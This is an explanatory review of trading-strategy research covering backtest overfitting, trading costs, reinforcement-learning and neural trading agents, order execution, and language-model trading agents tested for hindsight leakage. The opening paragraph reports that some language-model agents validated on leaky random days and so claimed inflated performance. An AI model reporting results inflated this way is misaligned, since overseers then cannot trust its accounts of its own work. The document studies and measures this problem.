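This was not a controlled experiment, because the agents chose their own validation method, and those running weaker language models more often validated on random days. But under one set of instructions, which required a gap between training and validation days, no agent's claim was more than 0.049 too high. Several agents running Anthropic's stronger models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, noticed the leak themselves and changed their method.

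### Costs, missing companies and lucky seeds

A strategy that earns 10% a year before costs, with 10% annual volatility, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Trading its full value every day at 3 basis points a trade costs 7.6% a year and lowers the ratio to 0.24, while trading its full value once a month lowers it only to 0.96. Gencay charged 3 basis points for commission and spread, plus the effect of each order on the price and the cost of borrowing shares to sell short. None of the standard price-based strategies he tested passed the deflated test, even at half those costs.

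A backtest on today's index members leaves out companies that have since failed or shrunk. This inflates results most for a strategy that buys shares after a fall, because the shares that fell and never recovered are missing. *9 mistakes quants make that cause backtests to lie*, an article from the vendor Lucena Research, reports that the omission inflated returns by 3% to 5% a year in the firm's own work. At a volatility of 15%, an extra 4% a year adds about 0.27 to the Sharpe ratio. Gencay's list of US shares has the same flaw. He points out that it should inflate the results of active strategies, which makes their failure more convincing.

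The random seed that sets a network's starting weights can also change the result. If seeds give Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 25 will have a ratio about 0.4 above the average, and a trader can't know beforehand which seed that will be. Language-model agents vary in the same way. Bencsik and colleagues gave the same instructions to groups of agents running Opus 5.5, and in most experiments the agents' returns in virtual money spanned more than 10 percentage points. None beat Everesteer's benchmark model. For seven of ten sets of instructions, the choice of language model explained less than half the variation between runs. Averaging over many runs, as Wood and colleagues did with DeePM, gives a fairer figure than any single run.

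### Fixing the plan in advance

When a researcher names a single strategy before looking at any results, SR₀ is zero and the strategy needs much less evidence to pass the deflated Sharpe ratio test. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) shows how to commit in advance for a whole study. On 2 November 2026 the researchers froze a plan that set the models, data splits, measures and rules for passing. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan so that any later edit would be visible. They also disclosed that, in a small breach, their software had printed the average and standard deviation of returns in the blind test data that same day.

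They also planted artificial signals of known strength in the data to see whether their tests would find them, because a test that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a signal of realistic size.

Blind data become less useful as a test the more often researchers use them. A researcher who checks ten revised models against the same hold-out data and keeps the best is using those data for another round of selection. Barton and colleagues recommend either fixing the definition of success beforehand or reporting every version tried. In their own work, one of 35 related definitions gave a profit significantly above zero, which is about what chance would produce.

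### What happened to strategies after their backtests

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms that users of the website Quantopian had written and backtested, each with at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest past loss were better predictors. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose writers had run more backtests.

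The 2.5% figure exaggerates the problem, because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios differed by a standard deviation of 0.5, and each had a five-year backtest free of overfitting, the backtests would still explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting.

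Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. On average, the strategies had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live record. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, according to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (Mathematical Investor, 2017) reports that only 18 of the 215 did better live than in their backtests, and 65 returned less than the risk-free rate.

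If every strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, luck alone would give about 54 of them a negative ratio over 4.6 years, so the number of losing strategies is less alarming than it looks. The fall in the median is the important result, and selection could account for all of it. If a bank ran 10.7-year backtests on 300 independent versions of a strategy with a true ratio of 0.31, it would expect the best one to show a ratio of about 1.20.

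Weak strategies can still be useful in combination. According to LeCompte in *Alternative Beta Live*, 349 such strategies in a later study by Suhonen and Lennkh had a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 from 2008 to 2017. The return was only 0.80% a year before costs, which implies a volatility below 1%, so the ratio must be for the combined portfolio rather than a typical strategy.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025, with returns rescaled to a volatility of 10% a year. The average strategy earned 4.1% in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after, so its Sharpe ratio fell from about 0.4 to 0.1.

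### Overfitting or a changed market?

Suppose a strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1 in a ten-year backtest but has earned nothing in two years of trading. If its true ratio is still 1, the probability of a result this bad is about 8%. If the backtest was overfitted and the true ratio was always 0.3, the probability is 34%. If the strategy once worked but a change in the market has reduced its true ratio to zero, the probability is 50%. Two years of results can't distinguish overfitting from a changed market. A changed market may justify retraining on recent data, but retraining an overfitted strategy usually fits it to new noise.

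Data held back from within the backtest period give better evidence of whether a strategy was overfitted or the market changed. A strategy that fails on purged blocks from the same years was overfitted, because it was trained on the same market. If it works on those blocks but fails later, a market change becomes a more likely explanation. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is therefore useful for diagnosis, even though it forecasts live profit poorly.

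Comparing many strategies also helps separate overfitting from market change. Overfitting should get worse with more attempts and more complicated rules, while a change in the market should also hurt simple rules that nobody tuned. Wiecki and colleagues found that the shortfall grew with the number of backtests. Suhonen and colleagues found that the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. To limit the influence of the 2008 crisis, they repeated their comparison using only the three years on either side of each launch. The median fall was still 62%, compared with 72% over the full records. McLean and Pontiff used the timing of the decline as another clue for published predictors, since gains due to luck vanish as soon as the original data end, while competition takes time to reduce returns.

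Liu's evidence points more towards market conditions. He compared each strategy with the average of all the others of the same type, such as momentum or value. After this adjustment, backtested performance barely predicted live performance, which suggests that the backtests mostly reflected a good period for the whole type. Strategies launched after an unusually strong year for their type also declined more, with a gap of over four percentage points between the hottest and coldest fifths.

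This can happen without any change in the market's rules, because a whole group of strategies can get lucky in the same year. Banks that launch momentum products after a good year for momentum are also selecting on past results, but they are choosing a launch date rather than parameters. Overfitting in the narrow sense of tuning one strategy until it fits explains less of Liu's data than of Suhonen's.

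Everesteer's contest contains a clearer case of market change. Agents could test their models on a practice year that fell between the training history and the four scored years. Of the valid runs in the controlled experiments, 96% scored below zero in the practice year, yet 98% scored above zero in all four later years. The market's patterns had reversed for a year and then returned. Overfitting can't explain the negative scores, because the models recovered without being changed. All the runs share one market history, though, so they are evidence of only one reversal.

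Some agents in a related experiment assumed that conditions in the practice year would persist. Eight of them reversed their forecasts and bet virtual money on the reversed forecasts. Of these 25 bets, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other bets.

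## Do trained networks and reinforcement-learning agents hold up out of sample?

Nearly all the public evidence on trained networks comes from backtests and has their usual problems. Some networks have earned high simulated profits on daily futures data over 15 years, but trading costs would take a large part of them, and one research group produced most of the best results. Reinforcement-learning agents that choose shares have done worse, and in one careful test they did no better than random selection. Learned policies hold up best when they only decide how to carry out a trade that someone has already chosen.

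### From the first agents to shared tools

In 2001 John Moody and Matthew Saffell trained a policy directly on its trading results instead of on forecasting prices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (2019), Zhang, Zohren and Roberts trained three kinds of deep-network agent on the 50 most liquid futures contracts, with data from 2005, and tested them from 2011 to 2019. The best was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible position (a full bet on a fall, no position or a full bet on a rise) and picks the highest. Its Sharpe ratio after costs was 1.29, compared with 0.44 for a rule that follows the past year's trend and 0.06 for holding every contract. For share indices alone, holding them did slightly better than the agent, at 0.69 against 0.65.

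These agents hardly looked beyond the next day. With a discount factor of 0.3, a reward two days away counted 30% as much as the next day's, and one three days away counted 9%. Training them this way is close to ordinary one-day-ahead training and avoids most of the slow correction that comes from bootstrapping. In the earlier single-state example, each update would close 7% of the gap instead of 0.1%.

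In 2020 Xiao-Yang Liu and colleagues released FinRL, an open-source library that made trading agents much easier to build, and contests based on it followed. Researchers have since compared many kinds of network on the same data and trained the same agent many times to see how much its results vary. The stricter tests have mostly been less encouraging than the early ones.

### Sixteen models on the same futures data

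In the broadest comparison, Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues trained 16 models directly on the Sharpe ratio, using daily data starting in 1990 for 65 futures contracts and currency pairs. They tested the models from 2010 to 2024 and refitted them every five years, so a model could trade for up to five years without learning from new data. For each model, they trained 50 copies and averaged the positions of the ten that did best on the validation data.

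The simplest model, AR(1), is a linear rule that uses the latest value of each input. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the days in order and keeps a running memory, and xLSTM is a newer version that can retain information for longer. Transformers, the design behind language models, compare all parts of the input at once. PatchTST is a transformer that first cuts the history into short blocks, and iTransformer compares input variables instead of days. VLSTM reweights the inputs each day before passing them to an LSTM, so it can give less weight to a noisy indicator. LPatchTST and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) combine an LSTM with a transformer.

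The table gives Sharpe ratios for eight of the models. The last two columns show the paper's annual returns minus a cost of one or two basis points per unit of trading.

| Model | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | All years | All years, 1 bp cost | All years, 2 bp cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 2.70 | 2.61 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 1.43 | 0.47 |
| LPatchTST | 2.37 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 1.34 | 0.39 |
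| TFT | 2.66 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.27 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| xLSTM | 1.68 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| AR(1) | 0.89 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| PatchTST | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.14 | −0.48 |
| iTransformer | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

PatchTST and iTransformer became popular by forecasting electricity use, traffic and weather, which have strong seasonal patterns. On futures they did no better than AR(1). All the leading models contain a recurrent memory, which Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues suggest helps a network filter out noise. This is plausible, but the comparison is sensitive to tuning. When they required every model to have between one and two million parameters, LPatchTST grew from 0.6 million to 1.7 million and its ratio fell from 2.29 to 0.56, although they described the ranking as essentially unchanged.

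The best networks remained profitable in all three five-year periods, which included the pandemic and the 2022 rate rises. Results varied much more from year to year. In 2020 VLSTM had a ratio of 0.10, while AR(1) reached 3.02. In 2022 VLSTM reached 3.82, while AR(1) had 1.37. In 2024 VLSTM's ratio was −0.10, and nine of the 16 models lost money.

If VLSTM's true ratio had been the same every year, its yearly results would have had a standard deviation of about 1. The actual standard deviation was 1.53, and luck alone would produce a figure that high less than once in a hundred such histories. The network's edge therefore probably changed from year to year, though it was positive on average.

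### What trading costs leave

VLSTM traded about 218 times the value of its positions each year, compared with 92 times for xLSTM and 9 times for iTransformer. Dividing its 24% annual return by its turnover gives a break-even cost of about 2.5 basis points. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues put typical futures costs at one basis point or less. At one basis point, VLSTM keeps about 60% of its return.

They also report that the ranking of the leading models hardly changed at costs of up to 5 basis points, but their own return and turnover figures imply that xLSTM overtakes VLSTM once costs pass 1.3 basis points, and that VLSTM loses money well before costs reach 5.

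Using a single trading cost for all contracts also understates the cost of trading the ones that earned the most. Milk, lumber and oats account for about a fifth of VLSTM's gross profit across the 65 contracts, and for a third of xLSTM's. All three trade thinly, which makes it hard to see the day's closing price and also trade at it, as the backtest assumes. Exchanges also cap the daily price move in some contracts, including lumber. A price that hits its cap often keeps moving the same way the next day, and a backtest counts that as a profit although almost nobody would have taken the other side of the trade at the capped price.

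In the most heavily traded contracts, the problem is instead that the network earns too little per trade. Its trades in two-year US government bonds broke even at a cost of just 0.04 basis points, so any realistic cost turns them into a loss.

### What the futures result leaves open

Luck in the search can't explain VLSTM's Sharpe ratio of 2.40, because the best of 10,000 worthless strategies would show a ratio of about 1.0 over 15 years. VLSTM also had a correlation of only 0.40 with a portfolio that held all the contracts, so market exposure explains little of the result.

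The use of many copies doesn't seem to explain it either. VLSTM again scored 2.40 with only 25 copies and an average of the best five. But this is little evidence of how a single network would perform. In DeePM, the futures model trained on its worst periods, even the best single network did clearly worse than the average of 25.

Hindsight is harder to rule out. Some of the same researchers built X-Trend, the retrieval network with VLSTM at its core, so they already knew that this design had worked on futures for many of the test years, which they couldn't have known in 2010. The choice of inputs may also have benefited from hindsight, since those inputs come from years of published work on trend-following.

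The strongest results, from this comparison and the 2019 paper on reinforcement learning, also share an author, Stefan Zohren, and a data vendor, Pinnacle Data. Any error in how Pinnacle joins successive contracts into one long series would affect both. DeePM may be a better guide to what a trader could earn, because its ratio of 0.93 over almost the same years is after costs. An independent group could settle much of the question by running the published VLSTM code on another vendor's data, with a day's delay before each trade and realistic costs for each contract.

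### One agent in two halves of 2025

Evidence on reinforcement learning for shares is weaker. Many recent agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps so that one lucky batch of experience can't change it drastically.

In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) trained PPO agents on data from 2023 and 2024, two strong years for US shares, and tested them on 2025. The agents traded 20 large US companies and the S&P 500 fund SPY. Some versions also received economic indicators, such as bond yields, or scores that a language model derived from company news. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio over five random seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

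| Inputs | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.33) |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 (0.69) | 1.00 (0.85) |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 (0.36) | 1.10 (0.70) |
| All of these | −0.27 (0.28) | 1.04 (0.42) |

US tariff announcements shook markets in the first half, and the second half was calmer. Yang concludes that the agents could not cope with the change in conditions. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Averaging over seeds doesn't reduce this error, because all five agents traded through the same six months.

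No version matched the SPY fund in the second half. SPY had a ratio of 1.76 and returned 11.9%, and its largest loss from a peak was 5.1%. The agent given only prices returned about as much, 11.3%, but its largest loss from a peak was 15.0%.

A single seed could have given a very different result from the average of five. The paper's test of trading costs uses only one seed, and that agent had a ratio of 1.16 at the standard cost in the first half of 2025. The five-seed average was 0.01, so the other four must have averaged about −0.28.

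The abstract also claims that the news scores had an information coefficient (their correlation with later returns) above 0.15 on held-out data. The paper's tables show average coefficients between 0.011 and 0.040, and these come from the training years. Two other figures there exceed 0.15, but they are a different measure, the average coefficient divided by its daily standard deviation. That measure was −0.044 in February 2025, the one month that Yang held back when choosing the language model's instructions. The news scores may therefore have had no real signal even before the market changed.

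### A hundred copies of one agent

Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained 100 copies of a PPO agent on data from 2016 to 2021 to hold 15 of 103 Taiwanese shares at a time. They used 2022–2024 for validation and tested the agents from January 2025 to July 2026. A portfolio split equally across all 103 shares gained 240% in the test period. The median agent gained 190%, and only 29 of the 100 beat that portfolio.

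To measure skill at choosing shares, Lin and colleagues built 200 random portfolios that traded as much as the agents. Each held 15 random shares and redrew them every 9.5 days on average. The median random portfolio gained 189% after costs, nearly the same as the median agent. In random pairings of an agent with one of these portfolios, the agent would have the higher return 51% of the time (95% interval 44% to 59%). The agents may have had a little skill, but not enough to cover their trading costs. The shares they held beat the average share by 1.5 basis points a day, while their trading cost 2.8.

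Better tuning didn't help much. The best setting tried, a learning rate three times higher, raised the median gain over the benchmark from 6.0% to 13.3% in the validation years. In the test period, it raised the number of winning agents only from 29 to 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A simple rule beat 82 of the 100 agents. It held the 15 shares with the highest returns over the past 60 days, updated daily, and gained 308% after costs. The network already received an input very close to the rule's signal. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network to copy the rule, 25 of 32 copies beat the simple holding, so the network could represent a profitable policy.

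This doesn't show that reinforcement learning should have found the rule, because the researchers picked it knowing that it worked in the test period. In the training years the signal earned less than it cost to trade, so an agent could increase its training reward by dropping it. Concept drift can explain this part of the failure, because trading on the link between past and future returns was more profitable in 2025–2026 than in 2016–2021.

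The training method also failed to optimize its own objective. When Lin and colleagues scored every policy by that objective, a typical random portfolio that bought 15 shares once and never traded again did better than any group of trained networks. Starting PPO from a policy that already scored well lowered the score. Neither failure involves new data, so a stable market would not have prevented them.

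All 103 companies survived to the end of the period, which inflates every return in the study. This bias matters less for the comparison with random portfolios, because their stocks came from the same list.

### Seeds, contests and the rules of execution

Returns varied widely across the 100 copies of the agent in the Taiwanese test, two of which gained 1,128% and 2,222%. Even with the same seed, the returns of five runs differed by up to 390 percentage points. A researcher who trained only one agent could have published an exceptional return that was due to luck.

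Published comparisons often rest on very few runs. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) presents a system that searches for share-picking formulas. Judged by a single run, the strongest competing method was a PPO agent, but over three seeds that agent's Sharpe ratio averaged −0.76, with a standard deviation of 2.20. The paper's own system completed its full run with only one seed, so we don't know how much its result would vary.

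Five seeds, the number Yang used, may also be too few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research on video games in which comparisons based on five runs per game showed an improvement more than half the time even though none existed. Market tests with so few runs can also show false improvements.

*FinRL Contests* (2025) reports a stock-trading contest in which three of the winning teams beat both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. The team with the best Sharpe ratio, 1.08, lost as much as 28% from a peak. The other two had high total returns but lost as much as 50% and 92%. After a 92% loss, an account has to grow about thirteenfold to get back to its peak, and most investors would have withdrawn their money long before then. Because contest winners are chosen by their results, the 1.08 probably overstates the Sharpe ratio the same team would get next time.

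Contestants have tried to make their agents more stable by combining several. In *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (2025), combining agents raised the Sharpe ratio by up to 0.21 over individual agents. The paper also describes running 2,048 simulated markets in parallel on graphics processors, which generated experience up to 1,746 times faster. This saves computing time but adds no new market history.

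Simulated rankings also depend on how the simulator fills orders. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) changed only the execution rules, keeping the agents, price paths and performance measure the same. The agents' ranking often changed on a two-asset benchmark but was more stable with a wider set of assets. Small gaps between agents on such leaderboards may therefore reflect the simulator's rules rather than the agents' skill.

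### Learning to place an order

Suppose a fund has already decided to buy 300 shares. It can buy immediately at the lowest price any seller is asking, which means paying the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Or it can post its own buying price and wait in a queue. Waiting saves the spread if a seller accepts that price, but costs more if the price rises first. This decision comes up with every order and looks much the same from one day to the next.

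In *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a trading policy by replaying every order on the Nasdaq exchange for 954 stocks over five days in 2019, which gave about 377,000 training episodes. They then tested the policy, without further training, on 1,964 stocks in 2020–2021 and 2,629 stocks in 2025–2026, none of which were among the training stocks.

Stocks differ greatly in how often they trade, so the policy measured time in the average gap between trades, order size in average trade sizes and price in average spreads. A wait of 30 gaps lasts one minute for a stock that trades every two seconds and half an hour for one that trades once a minute. In these units, the policy can receive similar inputs from two very different stocks.

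In 2020–2021 the policy saved 6.2 basis points per order compared with buying at once, and 2.4 compared with posting a price and waiting, which cost 17.5. Its costs were almost identical to those of a policy that had also trained on the test stocks' 2019 data. Tran and Yu warn that this similarity is weak evidence on its own, because each test stock supplied only about 0.05% of the other policy's data.

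Other results are more convincing. A policy trained only on one stock's five days of data lost the whole gain from learning. Retraining the 2019 policy on data from 2025–2026 would have improved it by only about a tenth of that gain. The policy also worked on cryptocurrencies, where it cost about as much as one trained on them, and on a second stock exchange. Ten of the test days on that exchange came after the researchers had frozen the policy, so hindsight could not have influenced the results for those days.

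When Tran and Yu trained the policy only on stocks with middling spreads and tested it on stocks with narrower or wider ones, it lost about a quarter of the gain from learning. Neither the measuring units nor any other way of presenting the data that they tried solved this problem. They recommend training on the full range of spreads where the policy will be used.

The estimated savings are probably too high. In the replay, other traders don't react to the policy's orders, and an order can trade only with the shares visible on one exchange. In about a third of the training episodes, the order was larger than the number of shares available at the best price, so buying at once looked more expensive than it would be for a fund that can use several exchanges.

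### Learning to quote prices

A market-maker earns the spread between its buying and selling prices, and its main risk is ending up with a large holding just before the price moves against it. Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published the classical solution in 2008, a formula that shifts both prices according to the current holding.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, compared this rule with reinforcement-learning agents on four US stocks. Apple and Tesla trade heavily, while McCormick, a spice company, and Twilio, a software company, trade much less. A second type of agent, called "robust", prepares for worse conditions than its model of the market predicts. The table gives Sharpe ratios. The robust agent was chosen by its Sharpe ratio on validation data.

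| Stock and year | Classical rule | Learned agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2019 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| Tesla, 2019 | 2.01 | 1.56 | 4.74 |
| McCormick, 2019 | 0.13 | −0.66 | −0.64 |
| Twilio, 2019 | −0.28 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Apple, 2020 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 5.52 |
| Tesla, 2020 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 3.95 |
| McCormick, 2020 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.79 |
| Twilio, 2020 | −0.48 | −0.08 | −0.27 |

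The learned agent beat the classical rule in five of the eight cases. Its clearest wins were in Apple and Tesla in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. The robust agent did much better on those two stocks, but partly by trading more cautiously, and its profit on Apple in 2020 was about half that of the ordinary learned agent. None of the agents made money on McCormick. A market-maker in a thinly traded stock has few chances to sell what it has just bought, and a more cautious policy reduces them further.

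These ratios are not comparable with the others in this section. In the paper's simulations, the Sharpe ratio is average daily profit divided by its standard deviation, and it is not annualized. If the results for real stocks use the same definition, 1.87 is about 30 when annualized, which is far too high to be a realistic forecast of profit.

The most likely cause is how the test fills orders. It uses only the quoted price to estimate how much of each order trades. Real orders fill more often when the price is about to move against them, because better-informed traders seek them out. If a market-maker buys one cent below the middle price and the price then falls by 1.2 cents on average, an apparent one-cent profit becomes a loss of 0.2 cents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out this effect and competition from other market-makers. In a more realistic test, the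 learned agent might still beat the classical rule, but the profits would probably be smaller.

### Why placing orders is easier to learn than choosing what to buy

The main difference between execution policies and trading strategies is how quickly evidence accumulates. If the cost of an order typically varies by 30 basis points for reasons unrelated to the policy, a saving of 2.4 basis points is two standard errors above zero after about 625 orders. A busy broker might handle that many in a morning, so an execution policy that stops working can be replaced within days. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach the same level of confidence, and by then the market may have changed.

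Feedback is also more complete. At any moment in the replay, Tran and Yu could calculate the immediate cost of each of the policy's five actions. A portfolio agent can also calculate what other holdings would have earned on a given day, but those returns mostly reflect that day's news, which won't recur.

The patterns probably last longer, too. An exchange's rules determine who is first in a queue, and those rules change rarely and with public notice, whereas traders can compete away a forecast of next month's return without any rule change. Market-making falls in between because it offers plenty of data but its profits depend on competitors. The narrowing of spreads since the 1990s shows how far competition can reduce those profits.

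Better execution can make an existing edge more profitable, but it can't create one. If VLSTM paid half a basis point per unit of trading instead of one, its ratio would rise from about 1.43 to 1.92. The same saving would raise iTransformer's ratio only from 0.34 to 0.36, because iTransformer trades little and has little edge.

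## Do language-model trading agents have skill?

Some traders now let a language model choose what to buy, usually without training it on market returns. In the best-controlled tests so far, these agents earned about as much as an investor would have by holding the market and the same styles of share, and their individual trades did no better than random ones. But they follow rules reliably and may be more useful for writing strategies than for trading.

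### From prompt to order

A language-model trading agent is a program that puts market data into a prompt, uses a language model to generate buy and sell decisions, and sends them to a broker or simulator. The learned policy is the model together with its prompt, so a developer can change the policy by editing the prompt.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a simple example from Alpha Arena, the start-up's real-money public contest. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the recent prices of six cryptocurrencies, some technical indicators and the state of the model's account. The model replied with a coin, a direction, a quantity and the leverage, which is borrowing that enlarges a position. It also set a profit target and a stop-loss, the prices at which the program would close the position.

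On 19 October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, trading an account worth $10,259, bought 0.62 bitcoin for about $67,000, 6.5 times the value of the account. Its written reasoning cited bitcoin's upward momentum. The program queried the model 443 times over the next 16 hours, and the model kept the position each time until the price reached the target. Bitcoin had risen 2.8%, and the account gained about 18%. If the price had fallen 1.5% to the stop-loss, the account would have lost about 10%.

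### Knowing how the test ends

Any backtest can leak future information through its data. A language model can also leak it through its parameters, because its training data include news and commentary written up to its knowledge cutoff. The training data of a 2025 model cover the crash of March 2020 and the rebound that followed. Giving the model only documents from March 2020 doesn't remove that information from its parameters.

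In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna recalled past share price moves by asking it, without giving it market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

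Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read earnings calls from 2019, even when the prompt told it to ignore later knowledge. In other research, models inferred hidden company names and dates from small clues. The survey also reports that the true knowledge cutoffs of 2026 models were three to six months earlier than their vendors stated. A test that starts right after the stated date is therefore less likely to cover events the model already knows about than it appears.

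The most thorough way to remove hindsight is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Ren and colleagues reported that a long-short portfolio based on such models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for portfolios based on two unrestricted models. If the models were otherwise equally good, hindsight produced 38% to 46% of the unrestricted ratios, and the rest was real predictability. The bias varies by task, and one study found it modest for forecasting next-day returns from news.

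### Five agents before and after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether trading agents lose their edge in periods after their language model's training data ends. They took five published designs, including FinMem, which keeps a layered memory of past events, and TradingAgents, which divides the work among analyst and trader agents. All five traded Nasdaq-100 stocks using OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023.

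The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the second and third quarters of 2021, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. The index rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, so a weaker market can't explain the decline.

A change in the market might still explain the difference in the agents' results between the two periods. Two half-years with the same index return can differ in volatility, in which shares did best and in how long trends lasted. The agents' designers also knew what had happened in 2021 and may have chosen rules that suited it. Six-month Sharpe ratios are also very imprecise, and the five agents' results aren't independent because they shared one model and the same two periods. A better test would have two similar models with different training cutoffs trade the same months.

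Li and colleagues also tested more directly for memory. They altered the prices, events or indicators shown to the agents at key moments in 2022 and 2023, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This suggests the agents relied little on their inputs, though a sensible trader might also keep a forecast after one indicator changes. The researchers then trained two smaller models further on data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on early 2022, which the training data included. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, but fell by about a fifth on data from outside that period. This result is the clearest because the further training was the only change.

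### Gaps in the published record

Most published results for these agents leave open whether the model already knew what happened in the test period. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies chosen to cover the main designs. Of the 16 for which model memory was relevant, 11 gave no information about whether the model could have known the test period. None fully documented how it handled the timing of information, the choice of assets, trading costs or the selection of a final configuration. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave full dates, eight never tested continuously for a full year.

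Some of the gaps could easily have inflated results. The FinMem study chose the agent's risk setting based on its return in the test period. A study of another agent, FinCon, considered only shares with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods, a count nobody could have known in advance. Xu and colleagues also cite a reproduction of TradingAgents in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. A poorly documented result may still be correct, but readers have no way to check it.

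### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang built the benchmark rta-bench-1 to close several of these gaps. It replays three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to 11 November 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large US companies. It can hold shares in up to ten of them and can't sell short. Its orders fill at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs included.

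Each period has a named version and a blind one, which replaces company names with codes, removes dates and rescales prices. Six small to mid-sized models, from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 91 runs in all. The table gives the average percentage return in the blind runs.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9 | −3.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7 | −8.4 | 6.3 |
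| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9 | −5.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2 | −18.6 | 12.1 |
| All 56 shares, equal amounts | 40.1 | −12.4 | 11.4 |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4 | −5.9 | 19.0 |

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, largely because they kept more than half of their money in cash on average. Holding cash didn't help in 2020 because they sold at the wrong time. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

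Wang emphasises that the trend-following rule beat every agent, which is true of 2020 and 2026, but in 2022 five of the six models did better. The rule was also the best of five textbook rules, and the other four did worse than the S&P 500 fund in 2026. Any method that held shares for a long time looks good in 2020, because Wang chose the 56 companies from those that are large today.

### Splitting the return

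To separate exposure from skill, Wang fitted a regression to each run's daily returns:

R − c = α + b₁·market + b₂·size + b₃·growth + b₄·momentum + noise.

Here R is the agent's return and c is the return on cash. The four factors are the returns from holding the market and from favouring small companies, growth companies, and recent winners. The coefficients b measure the agent's exposure to each factor, and the intercept α is the agent's alpha.

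No run had a statistically significant alpha. That alone proves little, because the alpha of a typical run had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The interval is probably too narrow, since all the models traded through the same three markets, but nothing in it suggests a large positive alpha. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return when Wang summed the absolute values of its components.

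Individual trades give more data than yearly returns. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the agents' choices trailed the S&P 500 fund by an average of 0.10% over the next five days, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. An edge at the top of that range would be worth about 4.5% a year if the money were always invested this way, so the data are consistent with a small edge but not a large one.

Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance alone would put about five in each group.

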